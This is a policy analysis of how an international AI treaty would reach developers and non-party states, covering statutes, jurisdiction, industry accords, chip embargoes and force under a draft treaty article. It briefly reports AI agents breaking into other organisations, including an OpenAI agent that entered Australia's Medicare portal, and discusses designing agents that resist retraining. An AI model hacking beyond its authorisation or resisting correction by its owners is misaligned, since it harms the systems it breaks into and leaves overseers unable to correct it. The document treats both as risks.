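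The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI without the consent of the United States or China. A state outside the treaty would therefore need enough votes in the Assembly rather than an agreement with either power. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether the no-harm rule covers AI and what care the rule requires. The court's climate opinion came almost 28 months after it was requested, so governments that wanted guidance before a treaty began would need to ask early.

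A successful claim for compensation might not help much either. Albania did not settle the Corfu Channel award until the 1990s, more than forty years after it was made. D's hospitals would need money within days of a serious cyber attack, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe.

The International Law Commission also wrote principles on compensating victims of hazardous activities. The principles recommend that states make the operator liable without proof of fault, so victims would not have to establish what reasonable care in AI training means, which is difficult. But the principles have the same scope as the 2001 prevention articles, so they would also leave out harm without physical consequences. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that scholars of AI governance have studied prevention much more than compensation across borders. Tran outlines a global compensation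 system but acknowledges that rivalry between states hinders the cooperation it would need.

These rules would help D most before any damage occurred. A state in continuing breach must stop whether or not it has caused damage, so D could demand that C assess its training runs, require its developers to report intrusions, and warn other countries. C might refuse, and probably no court could compel it. But C could take these precautions without joining the treaty or accepting its compute limit.

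## How a treaty between states reaches AI developers

If a developer in state A trains a model above the treaty's compute limit, A has broken the treaty, but the developer has broken the law only if A's own law applies the limit to companies.

In Britain a ratified treaty does not bind companies until Parliament passes a statute. In the Netherlands some treaty provisions apply directly once they are in force. Some United States treaties also apply directly, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court refused to enforce a treaty duty that Congress had not written into domestic law. A training limit backed by fines or prison would need a statute almost anywhere. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation on AI, so the United States might sign a treaty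 long before it has a law that could stop a training run.

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the law to carry it out eighteen months later. In eighteen months, a developer with 10,000 chips could finish four training runs at the 10²⁶ FLOP limit, and one with 100,000 chips could finish four runs ten times larger. Negotiators could avoid such a gap by requiring each state to pass its law before it ratifies.

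The statute would probably forbid large training runs without a licence and give a regulator power to enforce the ban. A developer would declare its chips and the size of a planned run, and the regulator would compare the declaration with the data centre's records and electricity use. International inspectors would then check the regulator's work or visit the site themselves.

A fine has to be very large to deter a company from a forbidden training run. Suppose the run is worth $10 billion to the company and the regulator catches half of such runs. If the company keeps the model even when caught, it expects to lose money only if the fine is above $20 billion. If the regulator destroys the model before it earns anything, a fine above $10 billion is enough. Courts rarely impose fines of either size, so the power to stop a run partway through matters more than the fine.

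### What remains after the state leaves

If B has a separate statute, the limit on its developers stays in force until B's legislature repeals it. When Britain left the European Union, for example, Parliament kept most EU rules as domestic law, and in 2023 it revoked almost 600 of them. By then, the European Commission and the EU's court had lost most of their power to enforce those rules in Britain. Companies therefore followed much the same rules for years under a different enforcer.

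Similarly, B's developers would still hold their licences and answer to their national regulator, but international inspectors could no longer enter without B's permission, and the other parties would have no claim under the treaty over a training run that started after B left. If the statute lets a minister set the compute limit, B could raise the limit within days without repealing the statute.

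In the United States, a president could probably give notice of withdrawal without Congress, but only Congress can repeal a statute. The law could therefore remain on the books for years after the country leaves the treaty. A government can also leave a law in place and stop enforcing it. In February 2025, President Trump told prosecutors to stop opening new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, with some exceptions, even though the United States remained a party to the anti-bribery convention that the act helps carry out.

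A treaty limit that applied directly, without a statute, would end on the day the withdrawal took effect. A treaty could instead require every party to pass a law that does not lapse on withdrawal. Legislatures would be reluctant to keep their own companies bound while rivals were free, but they might accept a law that stayed in force until they voted to repeal it. State D would still have no say in that vote, though the debate would give it some warning.

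### Reaching a company that trains abroad

A state has most control over what happens on its territory, where its officials can enter a data centre and switch it off. It can also regulate its nationals abroad. The International Court of Justice held in 1970 that a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, at least when deciding which state may bring a claim on its behalf. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to apply their criminal law to their nationals anywhere in the world, but only to individuals. An AI treaty that copied this clause would oblige A to prosecute its engineers for a forbidden run in C, but not the company that employed them, unless drafters explicitly added companies.

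A third way to reach a company is through its sales. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A law like this gives a state some power over developers it cannot inspect. But the act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market or into use, and a company that used a powerful model only to speed up its own research could avoid selling it in Europe.

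Finally, a state can order its chip makers and cloud companies (which rent out computing power) not to supply a developer. This can stop a training run before it finishes, whereas a sales ban usually applies only once the model exists.

Suppose a company incorporated in state A, a party to the treaty, wants to train a model with ten times the permitted computation. It rents 100,000 chips in state C, a non-party with no limit. A's options depend on how much of the company moves to C.

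| What moves to C | Territory | Nationality | Sales in A | Chips and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | No | Yes | Yes, if it sells there | Yes, if a supplier is in A |
| The run, under a new subsidiary | No | Through the parent company | Yes, if it sells there | Yes, if a supplier is in A |
| The whole company | No | Only staff who are A's citizens | Yes, if it sells there | Yes, if a supplier is in A |

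If a company moves only its training run abroad, A still has authority over the company as its national. A can order the managers at the company's headquarters to stop the run and fine them if they refuse. A subsidiary incorporated in C is harder to reach because it is C's national, so A would have to forbid the parent to own or fund it. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran already extend to foreign companies that Americans control. C could respond with a law forbidding the subsidiary to obey A, as the EU did in 1996 over the sanctions on Cuba, and the company's managers would then be unable to comply with both governments.

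If the whole company moves, A has little leverage over it except through A's market and suppliers. A could require developers to get permission before transferring their weights or headquarters abroad, but the rule must be in place before the company leaves. A company that uses C's own chips and never sells in A would be beyond A's reach.

If A itself withdraws, it keeps every power in the table, but the treaty no longer obliges it to use any of them. B is still a party, but it never had jurisdiction over this company based on territory or nationality, so it can only ban the model from its market or tell its own suppliers to refuse the company. D can ban the model too, though losing a small market probably wouldn't change the company's plans. B would have the same problem with a company that stayed in A and trained there after the withdrawal.

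### Whether AI companies move for lighter rules

There is little direct evidence on whether developers would move to escape a training limit, because governments have not yet imposed one strict enough to make moving worthwhile. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from Europe because it considered the rules unpredictable. Both cases concerned where to sell, and neither company moved its headquarters or its training to escape the rules.

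Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI gave it a strong reason to leave, so lighter safety rules were probably not the attraction. When Meta agreed to buy the company a few months later, China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal under its export laws. A home state may therefore still claim control over a company's technology after the company has left.

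In June 2026, Anthropic had a much stronger reason to consider moving, because an American government order forced it to switch off its two newest models. An Austrian official proposed attracting it to Europe, but in September it was still among the American companies at the White House. This suggests that modest safety rules would not drive out a leading developer. It is weaker evidence about a permanent compute limit, because the government soon lifted the order.

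A training run is easier to move than a company's headquarters, because it mainly requires access to chips elsewhere, while moving a headquarters means moving staff and investors' legal rights. OpenAI is already helping to build large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where energy and capital are plentiful. Economists studying polluting industries found that environmental rules affected trade more in industries that could move easily. If AI is similar, training runs will move long before companies do, which makes the nationality rule particularly important.

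### The White House Accord

When a state refuses or leaves a treaty, its developers may still have made promises of their own. The most prominent American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the accord, which describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, including for hacking, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would independently assess the monitoring, and a committee of the board would oversee the whole arrangement. None of these layers limits how large a model a company may train.

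The wording is also weak. The companies write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and they use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken such a statement. Its writer worked at the US government's committee on foreign investment, where the law requires security agreements with companies to be verifiable and enforceable.

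That criticism is mostly right, but it omits the Accord's closing line, in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this". Observers can check whether a company has kept a commitment to have an outside auditor. The Accord also became more precise on 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

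The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the promises could have legal force because they are public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that breaks them. That would be easier if the company had falsely claimed to have an auditor than if it had openly dropped the Accord because a rival had, since an open departure deceives nobody. The FTC is also part of the government whose withdrawal from a treaty would have made the promises necessary. It is already investigating several AI companies, and its chairman is vice chair of a White House group studying how existing liability law applies to AI, as Baker Botts notes.

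The Cato Institute also welcomes the companies' freedom to choose auditors without a government licence, which spares them a slow approval system. A state like D has less reason to welcome this freedom, because the company pays the auditor and could replace a strict one, and the Accord gives other governments no right to read the results.

Some companies have made promises directly to foreign governments. In November 2026 Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands joined ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments, and that the United States, China,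 Google and Meta have not signed.

The Paris call gives Norway a promise from two leading American developers that does not depend on American membership of a treaty. D could ask to join, since the call remains open. D would be better protected if it also wrote the same promises into its contracts for AI services, because it could then sue for breach or stop paying. But a contract would help only while the developer wants D's business.

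### OpenAI's proposal and its competitive cost

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to a limit on capability. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues that the industry should limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safeguards and human abilities improve. Developers should also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each capability threshold. The proposal sets no number or timetable and names no enforcer. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

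OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the actual next word (in practice, often part of a word) a geometric mean probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would not allow more capable models as training methods improved.

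But perplexity would be harder for a treaty to use than computation. Inspectors can estimate the computation used in a training run from its chips and electricity consumption, but to measure perplexity they need access to the model and a test text that it was not trained on. The score also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into units. Further training can make a model much better at acting as an agent, including at hacking, without improving its perplexity. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

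OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A News explains that OpenAI sees this as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without falling behind. But a developer could use the same reasoning as an excuse to stop being cautious once a major rival ignores the standards.

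The September pause shows that a company will sometimes hold back alone. So does Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, reported in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These delays are short and also serve the companies' own interests, since a developer whose agents keep breaking into other organisations risks lawsuits and regulation. Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes. A five-year compute limit would last many times longer than that lead, and would erase it if China did not accept the limit.

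In the proposal's strongest sentence, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, that would hold even if every competitor defected. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether its method gave up control, and it would be making that decision while losing customers.

Antitrust law also makes it difficult for companies to agree on limits among themselves, because it restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival developers, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, doubted that they would easily agree. Days later Altman wrote that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more confidence in their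 safety work, and praised the idea of independent auditors (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). This is reasonable for auditors, which each company can hire separately, but a shared ceiling on model capabilities is much closer to the kind of agreement that antitrust law targets.

A statute would remove that difficulty and also bind companies that had made no commitments. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for legislation requiring risk assessments and independent testing. But a statute in state A binds a rival in state C only if that rival needs A's customers or suppliers. Altman said international coordination was the clearest area where OpenAI would need official support, in effect admitting that companies cannot replace a treaty.

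### AI agents that follow a treaty

Another proposal would build the treaty into the AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents that obey their users except when doing so would violate a designated treaty. A military agent, for example, would refuse an order to attack another party's power grid if the treaty prohibited it. States could then trust one another's agents without comprehensive monitoring, which governments might reject as too intrusive.

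The article covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later. A treaty would therefore need domestic law to make developers build their commercial agents in the same way. The article's framework would not have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because it was a private company's agent. The article mentions that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on agents meeting certain standards. Such a condition would still apply after B's withdrawal, because the countries that imposed it would still control their own markets.

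Whether B's own agents would keep complying after B withdrew depends first on what they are told to follow. If the designers tell an agent to respect B's current treaty obligations, it should stop refusing on the day the withdrawal takes effect. The result may be the same if they give it the treaty's full text, because an agent that interpreted the withdrawal clause well would conclude that B was no longer bound. Drafters could change this by stating that certain duties continue after withdrawal, such as a duty to warn non-parties of serious incidents for another year.

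B could also retrain the agents or replace them with others that ignore the treaty. It would own the weights, and removing a safeguard takes far less computation than training a model from scratch. Retraining the agents secretly during the notice period would break the treaty, but the other parties might not detect it.

Designers could try to prevent this by making agents resist retraining, but that would be dangerous. An AI system that stops its lawful owner from changing it is close to the loss of control that the treaty is meant to prevent. If the agent had misread the treaty, nobody could easily correct it. A safer design would let B change its agents only with a key held jointly with the other parties, but this would face the same problems as a shared lock on chips.

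Agents that follow a treaty could still make the notice period more reliable. Without them, B's officials could start breaking the treaty's rules on the day they gave notice. Thousands of agents refusing to take part would delay any gain from the breach until B had altered each model they ran on.

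## Trade limits, chip supply and force against states that refuse

If state C's government has refused the treaty, no law in A or B can stop a developer in C that needs no customers or suppliers in either state. The parties would have to deal with C's government instead. They could reward it for joining, make staying outside expensive, cut off its supply of chips or, in the most extreme proposal, destroy its data centres. State D cannot build frontier AI, so the parties have no such reason to act against it, but several of these measures would still affect it because they apply to every non-party.

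### What the parties could offer

The mildest approach is to reward membership. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful AI, and having richer parties provide lower-income countries with money and technical help. The money matters because monitoring costs a small economy proportionally more than a large one. MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of the monitoring in the early years, when few states share the cost, so later members could join more cheaply.

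D would gain from this offer and give up almost nothing, since it has no frontier programme to close. But it would want some assurance that access would last. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly a supplier's government can cut off access. The parties could ease that concern by making access a treaty right that no single government may suspend.

C is harder to persuade, because the parties would be asking it to give up its chance to build better models in return for supervised use of existing ones. A security guarantee might appeal to it more. Scher and colleagues list security among the possible benefits of membership, though they don't say what the parties would promise. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, then ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1975 under American pressure. The pressure worked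 largely because South Korea relied on American troops to defend it against the North. A could offer to protect C against a rival with more advanced AI, but the offer would matter little to a government that did not rely on A for its defence.

### Trade bans in the ozone treaty

If rewards fail, the parties can restrict trade with non-parties. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 required parties to ban imports of the main chemicals, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators, from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to non-parties starting in 1993.

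The parties to the Montreal Protocol limited trade in products as well as in the chemicals themselves, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They listed products containing CFCs, such as car air conditioners and refrigerators, and agreed to stop importing these from non-parties. They also agreed to consider a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which could have covered most electronics.

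South Korea had a lot to lose from that last threat, because it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989 and its main markets were in the United States and Europe. It could probably have become self-sufficient in the chemicals, since its own factories met 36 per cent of its demand in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, but it joined in 1992. A year later the parties dropped the idea after deciding that detecting traces of CFCs in finished goods would cost far more than it was worth. The threat had helped to bring in an important member even though the parties could not have carried it out.

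India and China would not join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million for when India and China joined. Membership then rose quickly and now includes every UN member state. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the fund's effect from that of the trade bans. The two probably reinforced each other, because each new member shrank the market left to countries outside the treaty.

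The ozone bans were also meant to stop factories from moving to non-parties, and Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about which of the two aims had mattered more. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on a possible plastics treaty, also presents such rules as a way to encourage ratification and to stop outsiders from benefiting without making an effort of their own.

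An AI treaty should in particular copy paragraph 8 of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, which lets parties keep importing from a non-party if they determine that it is complying fully and it has submitted data to show this. D, unlike C, could use such a rule to stay outside an AI treaty, report that nobody on its territory was training above the limit, and keep its trade. Under the later text, a state also counts as a non-party only for the chemicals whose controls it has not accepted. A state that had accepted a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but refused a later cut to 10²⁵ could likewise keep the benefits attached to the first limit.

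The ozone fund would be harder to copy. It paid for things an accountant could check, such as converting a refrigerator factory, but C's main loss would be the value of an AI system it never built, which nobody can audit. The fund's budgets for 1991 to 1999 totalled about $1.3 billion, whereas a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and climate clubs

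The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade with non-parties more tightly for more dangerous chemicals. Parties may never transfer chemicals on its first list, which includes sarin and mustard gas, to a non-party. Since April 2000, the treaty has also banned all trade with non-parties in chemicals on the second list, which are mainly weapon ingredients with some commercial uses. Parties may export chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, to non-parties if the buyer's government certifies that they are for permitted purposes and will not be passed on.

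These rules gave companies a reason to support the convention. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention five days before it entered into force. Another reason for the vote was that the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. The convention now has 193 parties, but the trade rules have not brought in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, whose reasons for staying out concern security far more than trade.

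Such rules can punish outsiders that have no choice about joining. The trade bans apply to Taiwan, which cannot join because most states do not recognise it as a state. An AI treaty would face the same problem on a larger scale, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their agreement and accept inspections, as it already does under the NPT.

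In his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty. Members of a club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on every import from a non-member. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club that made a serious effort to cut emissions was stable. At a price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to attract most regions. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff was too low to keep a large club together, because members saved more by leaving than they lost to the tariff.

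The last result matters most for AI. Suppose C earns 20 per cent of its national income from exports to the parties. A 3 per cent tariff would cost it at most about 0.6 per cent of its income, even if its exporters absorbed the whole tariff. If C's government expects frontier AI to raise national income by 5 per cent, or to decide a war, it will pay the tariff and keep training. A general tariff would work better on a government that expected little from frontier AI, but that government would also be less dangerous outside the treaty. D has no training to stop, so a tariff would only get it to sign the treaty.

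MIRI also recommends import bans on AI services from non-parties, which would protect companies in A and B from competitors with lighter rules. The parties could block a chatbot run from C, but they could not tell whether a forbidden model had helped to design a medicine or write an accounting program. The ban on goods made with CFCs failed for the same reason.

### Denying chips

A chip embargo can be useful without changing C's mind because it targets the chips C needs to build frontier AI. The supply chain depends on unusually few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, using only a few plants for AI chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the fast memory that the chips require.

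Under the MIRI draft, parties would use these bottlenecks against every non-party. Article I allows only parties to own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised, and Article VI presumes that parties will refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment to make them. Parties would also need authorisation from the treaty's inspectorate to sell non-parties other "advanced" chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology is about fifteen years old, and the definition covers the processors in ordinary phones and many cars, which D could import only with the inspectorate's permission.

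Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the draft has no exemption for non-parties that comply. Scher and colleagues intend the difference in treatment between members and outsiders as an incentive to join. It would be a powerful incentive for D, but it would make D's membership hard to describe as voluntary.

An embargo would work slowly against C. Suppose C has 100,000 chips when sales stop, and a fifth of its remaining stock wears out each year. After five years it would have about 33,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 35 days instead of 12. Better training methods could more than offset the loss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, C's remaining chips could do about 80 times as much useful training as its original 100,000 could at the start.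 Progress in training methods would probably slow if the leading countries restricted research, as the draft requires, and C had to continue on its own. But C's methods would need to improve by only 25 per cent a year to offset its chip losses.

MIRI acknowledges that, in the extreme case, such progress could erase the coalition's advantage, though it thinks a state with few chips would need many years. It also worries that researchers will move to non-parties, since so few people can advance the frontier. The draft would therefore forbid parties and their people from assisting prohibited research anywhere. An engineer from A who worked in C's laboratory would be committing a crime.

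Smuggling would weaken the embargo further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In about eight days, 140,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ run, although they would be much less useful scattered among many buyers than in one building. A worldwide embargo would leave smugglers fewer places to buy, and the draft would track each chip from the factory. But the embargo would also make C willing to pay more for smuggled chips.

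Governments also change what they deny. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 his administration tightened its limits on remote access to Nvidia's chips. An embargo under a treaty might be steadier, because no government could relax it alone. But it would have to cover rented computing from the start, or C could train AI models in another country without importing chips.

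Whether the embargo can work depends mostly on China. According to MIRI, China is trying to reproduce every step of the supply chain, but progress has been slow. If China joins, its factories fall under the same inspection, and a smaller builder like C has almost nowhere to buy chips. If China refuses, it can supply itself and sell to C. Withdrawal could also weaken the embargo, because a departing party that made chips could supply everyone the treaty had cut off. MIRI's requirement that a departing state give up its chip-making equipment is meant to prevent this.

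### What pressure achieved on India, Pakistan and Israel

Governments have tried something similar with nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons.

| State | Main pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| India | Limits on nuclear trade after its 1974 test; sanctions after its 1998 tests | The United States waived most sanctions in 2001, and nuclear suppliers reopened civil trade in 2008 |
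| Pakistan | American aid cuts in 1979 and 1990; sanctions after its 1998 tests | The United States resumed aid in the 1980s and again in 2001, when it needed help in Afghanistan |
| Israel | American visits to its main reactor in the 1960s | The United States ended the visits in 1969 and tolerated an arsenal that Israel never acknowledged |

None of the three gave up its weapons or joined the treaty, but the pressure had some effect. After India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes in a nuclear test, the exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control such sales. India did not test again for 24 years, though politics and technical preparation explain part of that delay. It later accepted international inspection of 14 of its 22 power reactors in exchange for the right to buy fuel and equipment. The deal rewarded India for staying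 outside the NPT, but it also brought more of its reactors under inspection than decades of refusing to trade with it had.

Pakistan built its nuclear programme despite supply controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan brought centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought parts through front companies. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If C developed its own AI chips under an embargo, it could likewise sell the technology to other states that the parties had cut off.

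The United States eased pressure on each of these countries when it wanted something else from them. It would be tempted to do so again if C were an important ally or held something the parties needed. The Tribune reports, for example, that India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology and supply chains. The United States would find it awkward to cut off a fellow member for refusing a treaty.

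Scher and colleagues accept that the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop these three. They argue that an AI treaty must not fail this way even once, because a single superintelligence built outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, delay is useful but not enough on its own. Most other AI systems are more like nuclear weapons, in that one more country with them makes everyone somewhat less safe. For those systems, a few years' delay might justify an embargo.

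### Using force under Article XII

Article XII, the MIRI draft's final measure, lets parties take "Protective Actions" against any state they believe is developing superintelligence, including states that left the treaty or never joined.

Suppose C starts a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft's limit. Under Article II, the parties must assume that any unauthorised run above the limit is aimed at superintelligence. A may therefore act once it has "credible evidence" of the run. Unless time is short, it should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, A may sabotage C's systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, provided the action is necessary and proportionate.

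A must publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing C's government. It must stop when the inspectorate certifies that the activity has ended, when C verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or when A itself decides that the danger has passed. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as aggression.

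These limits are weaker than they appear. A run could start the process with only about half the estimated computation behind DeepSeek's R1, and a thousand chips could finish such a run in just over three weeks. The head of the inspectorate can also lower the computation limit immediately for 30 days, without a vote, if waiting would be a security risk. C might therefore begin a run below the limit and learn halfway through that C had become a possible target.

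A also judges its own evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons. Mistakes would be easier to make about AI, because much of what distinguishes a forbidden run from permitted computing happens inside the chips. The Executive Council reviews each action only after it has begun, and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

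MIRI's *Summary* defends the article on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state's security. It argues that governments that understood the danger would attack a reckless project whether or not a treaty mentioned it, so the treaty should offer them alternatives and set limits. Scher and colleagues add that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence, because C would know in advance what it was risking. They compare the article to the treatment of Iran, including the computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025.

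The defence depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause catastrophe. If it would almost certainly kill everyone, including C's own people, even a dangerous strike could be justified. If the chance is 1 per cent and the strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war between nuclear powers, the strike might be the greater danger. Article XII provides no way to compare these risks and leaves the judgment to whichever party acts first, which may be a commercial or military rival of C.

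### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. Force on C's territory could be lawful in three main ways.

| Basis | What the law requires | Problem in C's case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack or, on a disputed view, an imminent one | Training a model is not an attack |
| Security Council authorisation | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | A permanent member could protect C or itself |
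| Consent | Agreement by the state where the force takes place | C never agreed |

Article XII relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may use force before it is attacked. Under the traditional test, which comes from an 1837 dispute over a British attack on an American steamship, the Caroline, the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Force against a training run with weeks to go would fail this test, because the state would have time to deliberate and to choose other means.

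A could argue that waiting makes no sense, because its last chance to stop a superintelligence may come before the system exists. Some lawyers and governments read "imminent" to include a last chance to prevent an attack, but they usually have in mind an enemy who plans to strike. C might only intend to sell a better product, and the danger might come from losing control of it. Treating a possible accident as an armed attack would stretch self-defence much further than treating a hostile weapons programme as one, and could justify wars over many other risky technologies.

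The most relevant precedent goes against Article XII. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it started operating, claiming self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the raid also backfired, leading Iraq to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. After an attack on its data centre, C could similarly spread its remaining chips among smaller buildings. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but that sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

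The Security Council has more power than any single state. If it decides that C's project threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions on C or authorise force, whether or not C has joined the AI treaty. If the United States and China agreed to act, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. They could plausibly get this against a small country without a powerful ally. The Council could not act against Russia, China or the United States, because each could veto the resolution. The countries most able to build frontier AI are therefore among the best protected from lawful force.

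Scher and colleagues cite the Council's powers as a precedent for Article XII, but those powers belong to the Council as a whole. Some of their other examples are better precedents for sanctions than for unilateral strikes. Iraq, Iran and North Korea had all joined the NPT, and the Council had imposed its own demands on each. The draft would give individual parties authority over states that had accepted no obligation.

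B's consent leaves it with less protection than C has. By ratifying, B would have accepted the possibility of protective actions, including after withdrawal. African Union members gave comparable consent in the Union's founding treaty, which allows it to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. It is doubtful that B's consent would survive its withdrawal, because a state that withdraws from a treaty normally no longer has to carry it out. C's position is simpler, since an agreement between A and B cannot take away C's rights under the UN Charter. If A attacked unlawfully, C could defend itself and ask D to help.

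An unlawful force clause could endanger the rest of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms, and the Convention does not let states keep the other articles. A court would probably avoid this result by reading Article XII as permitting only force that the UN Charter already allows, but the article would then add little. Sanctions, visa bans and refusals to sell chips do not generally count as force and would be much easier to defend.

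Threats have the same legal problem, and a state that signs under threat may still not comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten airstrikes. It gave up a large declared stockpile, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after it joined.

### Rules made by two governments

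Article XII might protect D from C, but D would face other dangers in return. A strike near its border could cut off its electricity or start a regional war, and the text provides no compensation for bystanders. An embargo could deny D ordinary computer chips. The draft gives D no vote on either measure, because the United States and China would set the policy. MIRI's *Summary* says the council may "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of those two countries. The Tribune describes a similar danger in the existing dialogue between Washington and Beijing.

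This is a serious objection even for someone who believes the risk is real. D never agreed to the danger from C's training run or to a bombing campaign to stop it, and being at risk from C does not mean that D supports whatever A decides to do. D also has reason to doubt that A and B would apply the rules evenly, since they have the largest AI industries and would be deciding which other countries may have one.

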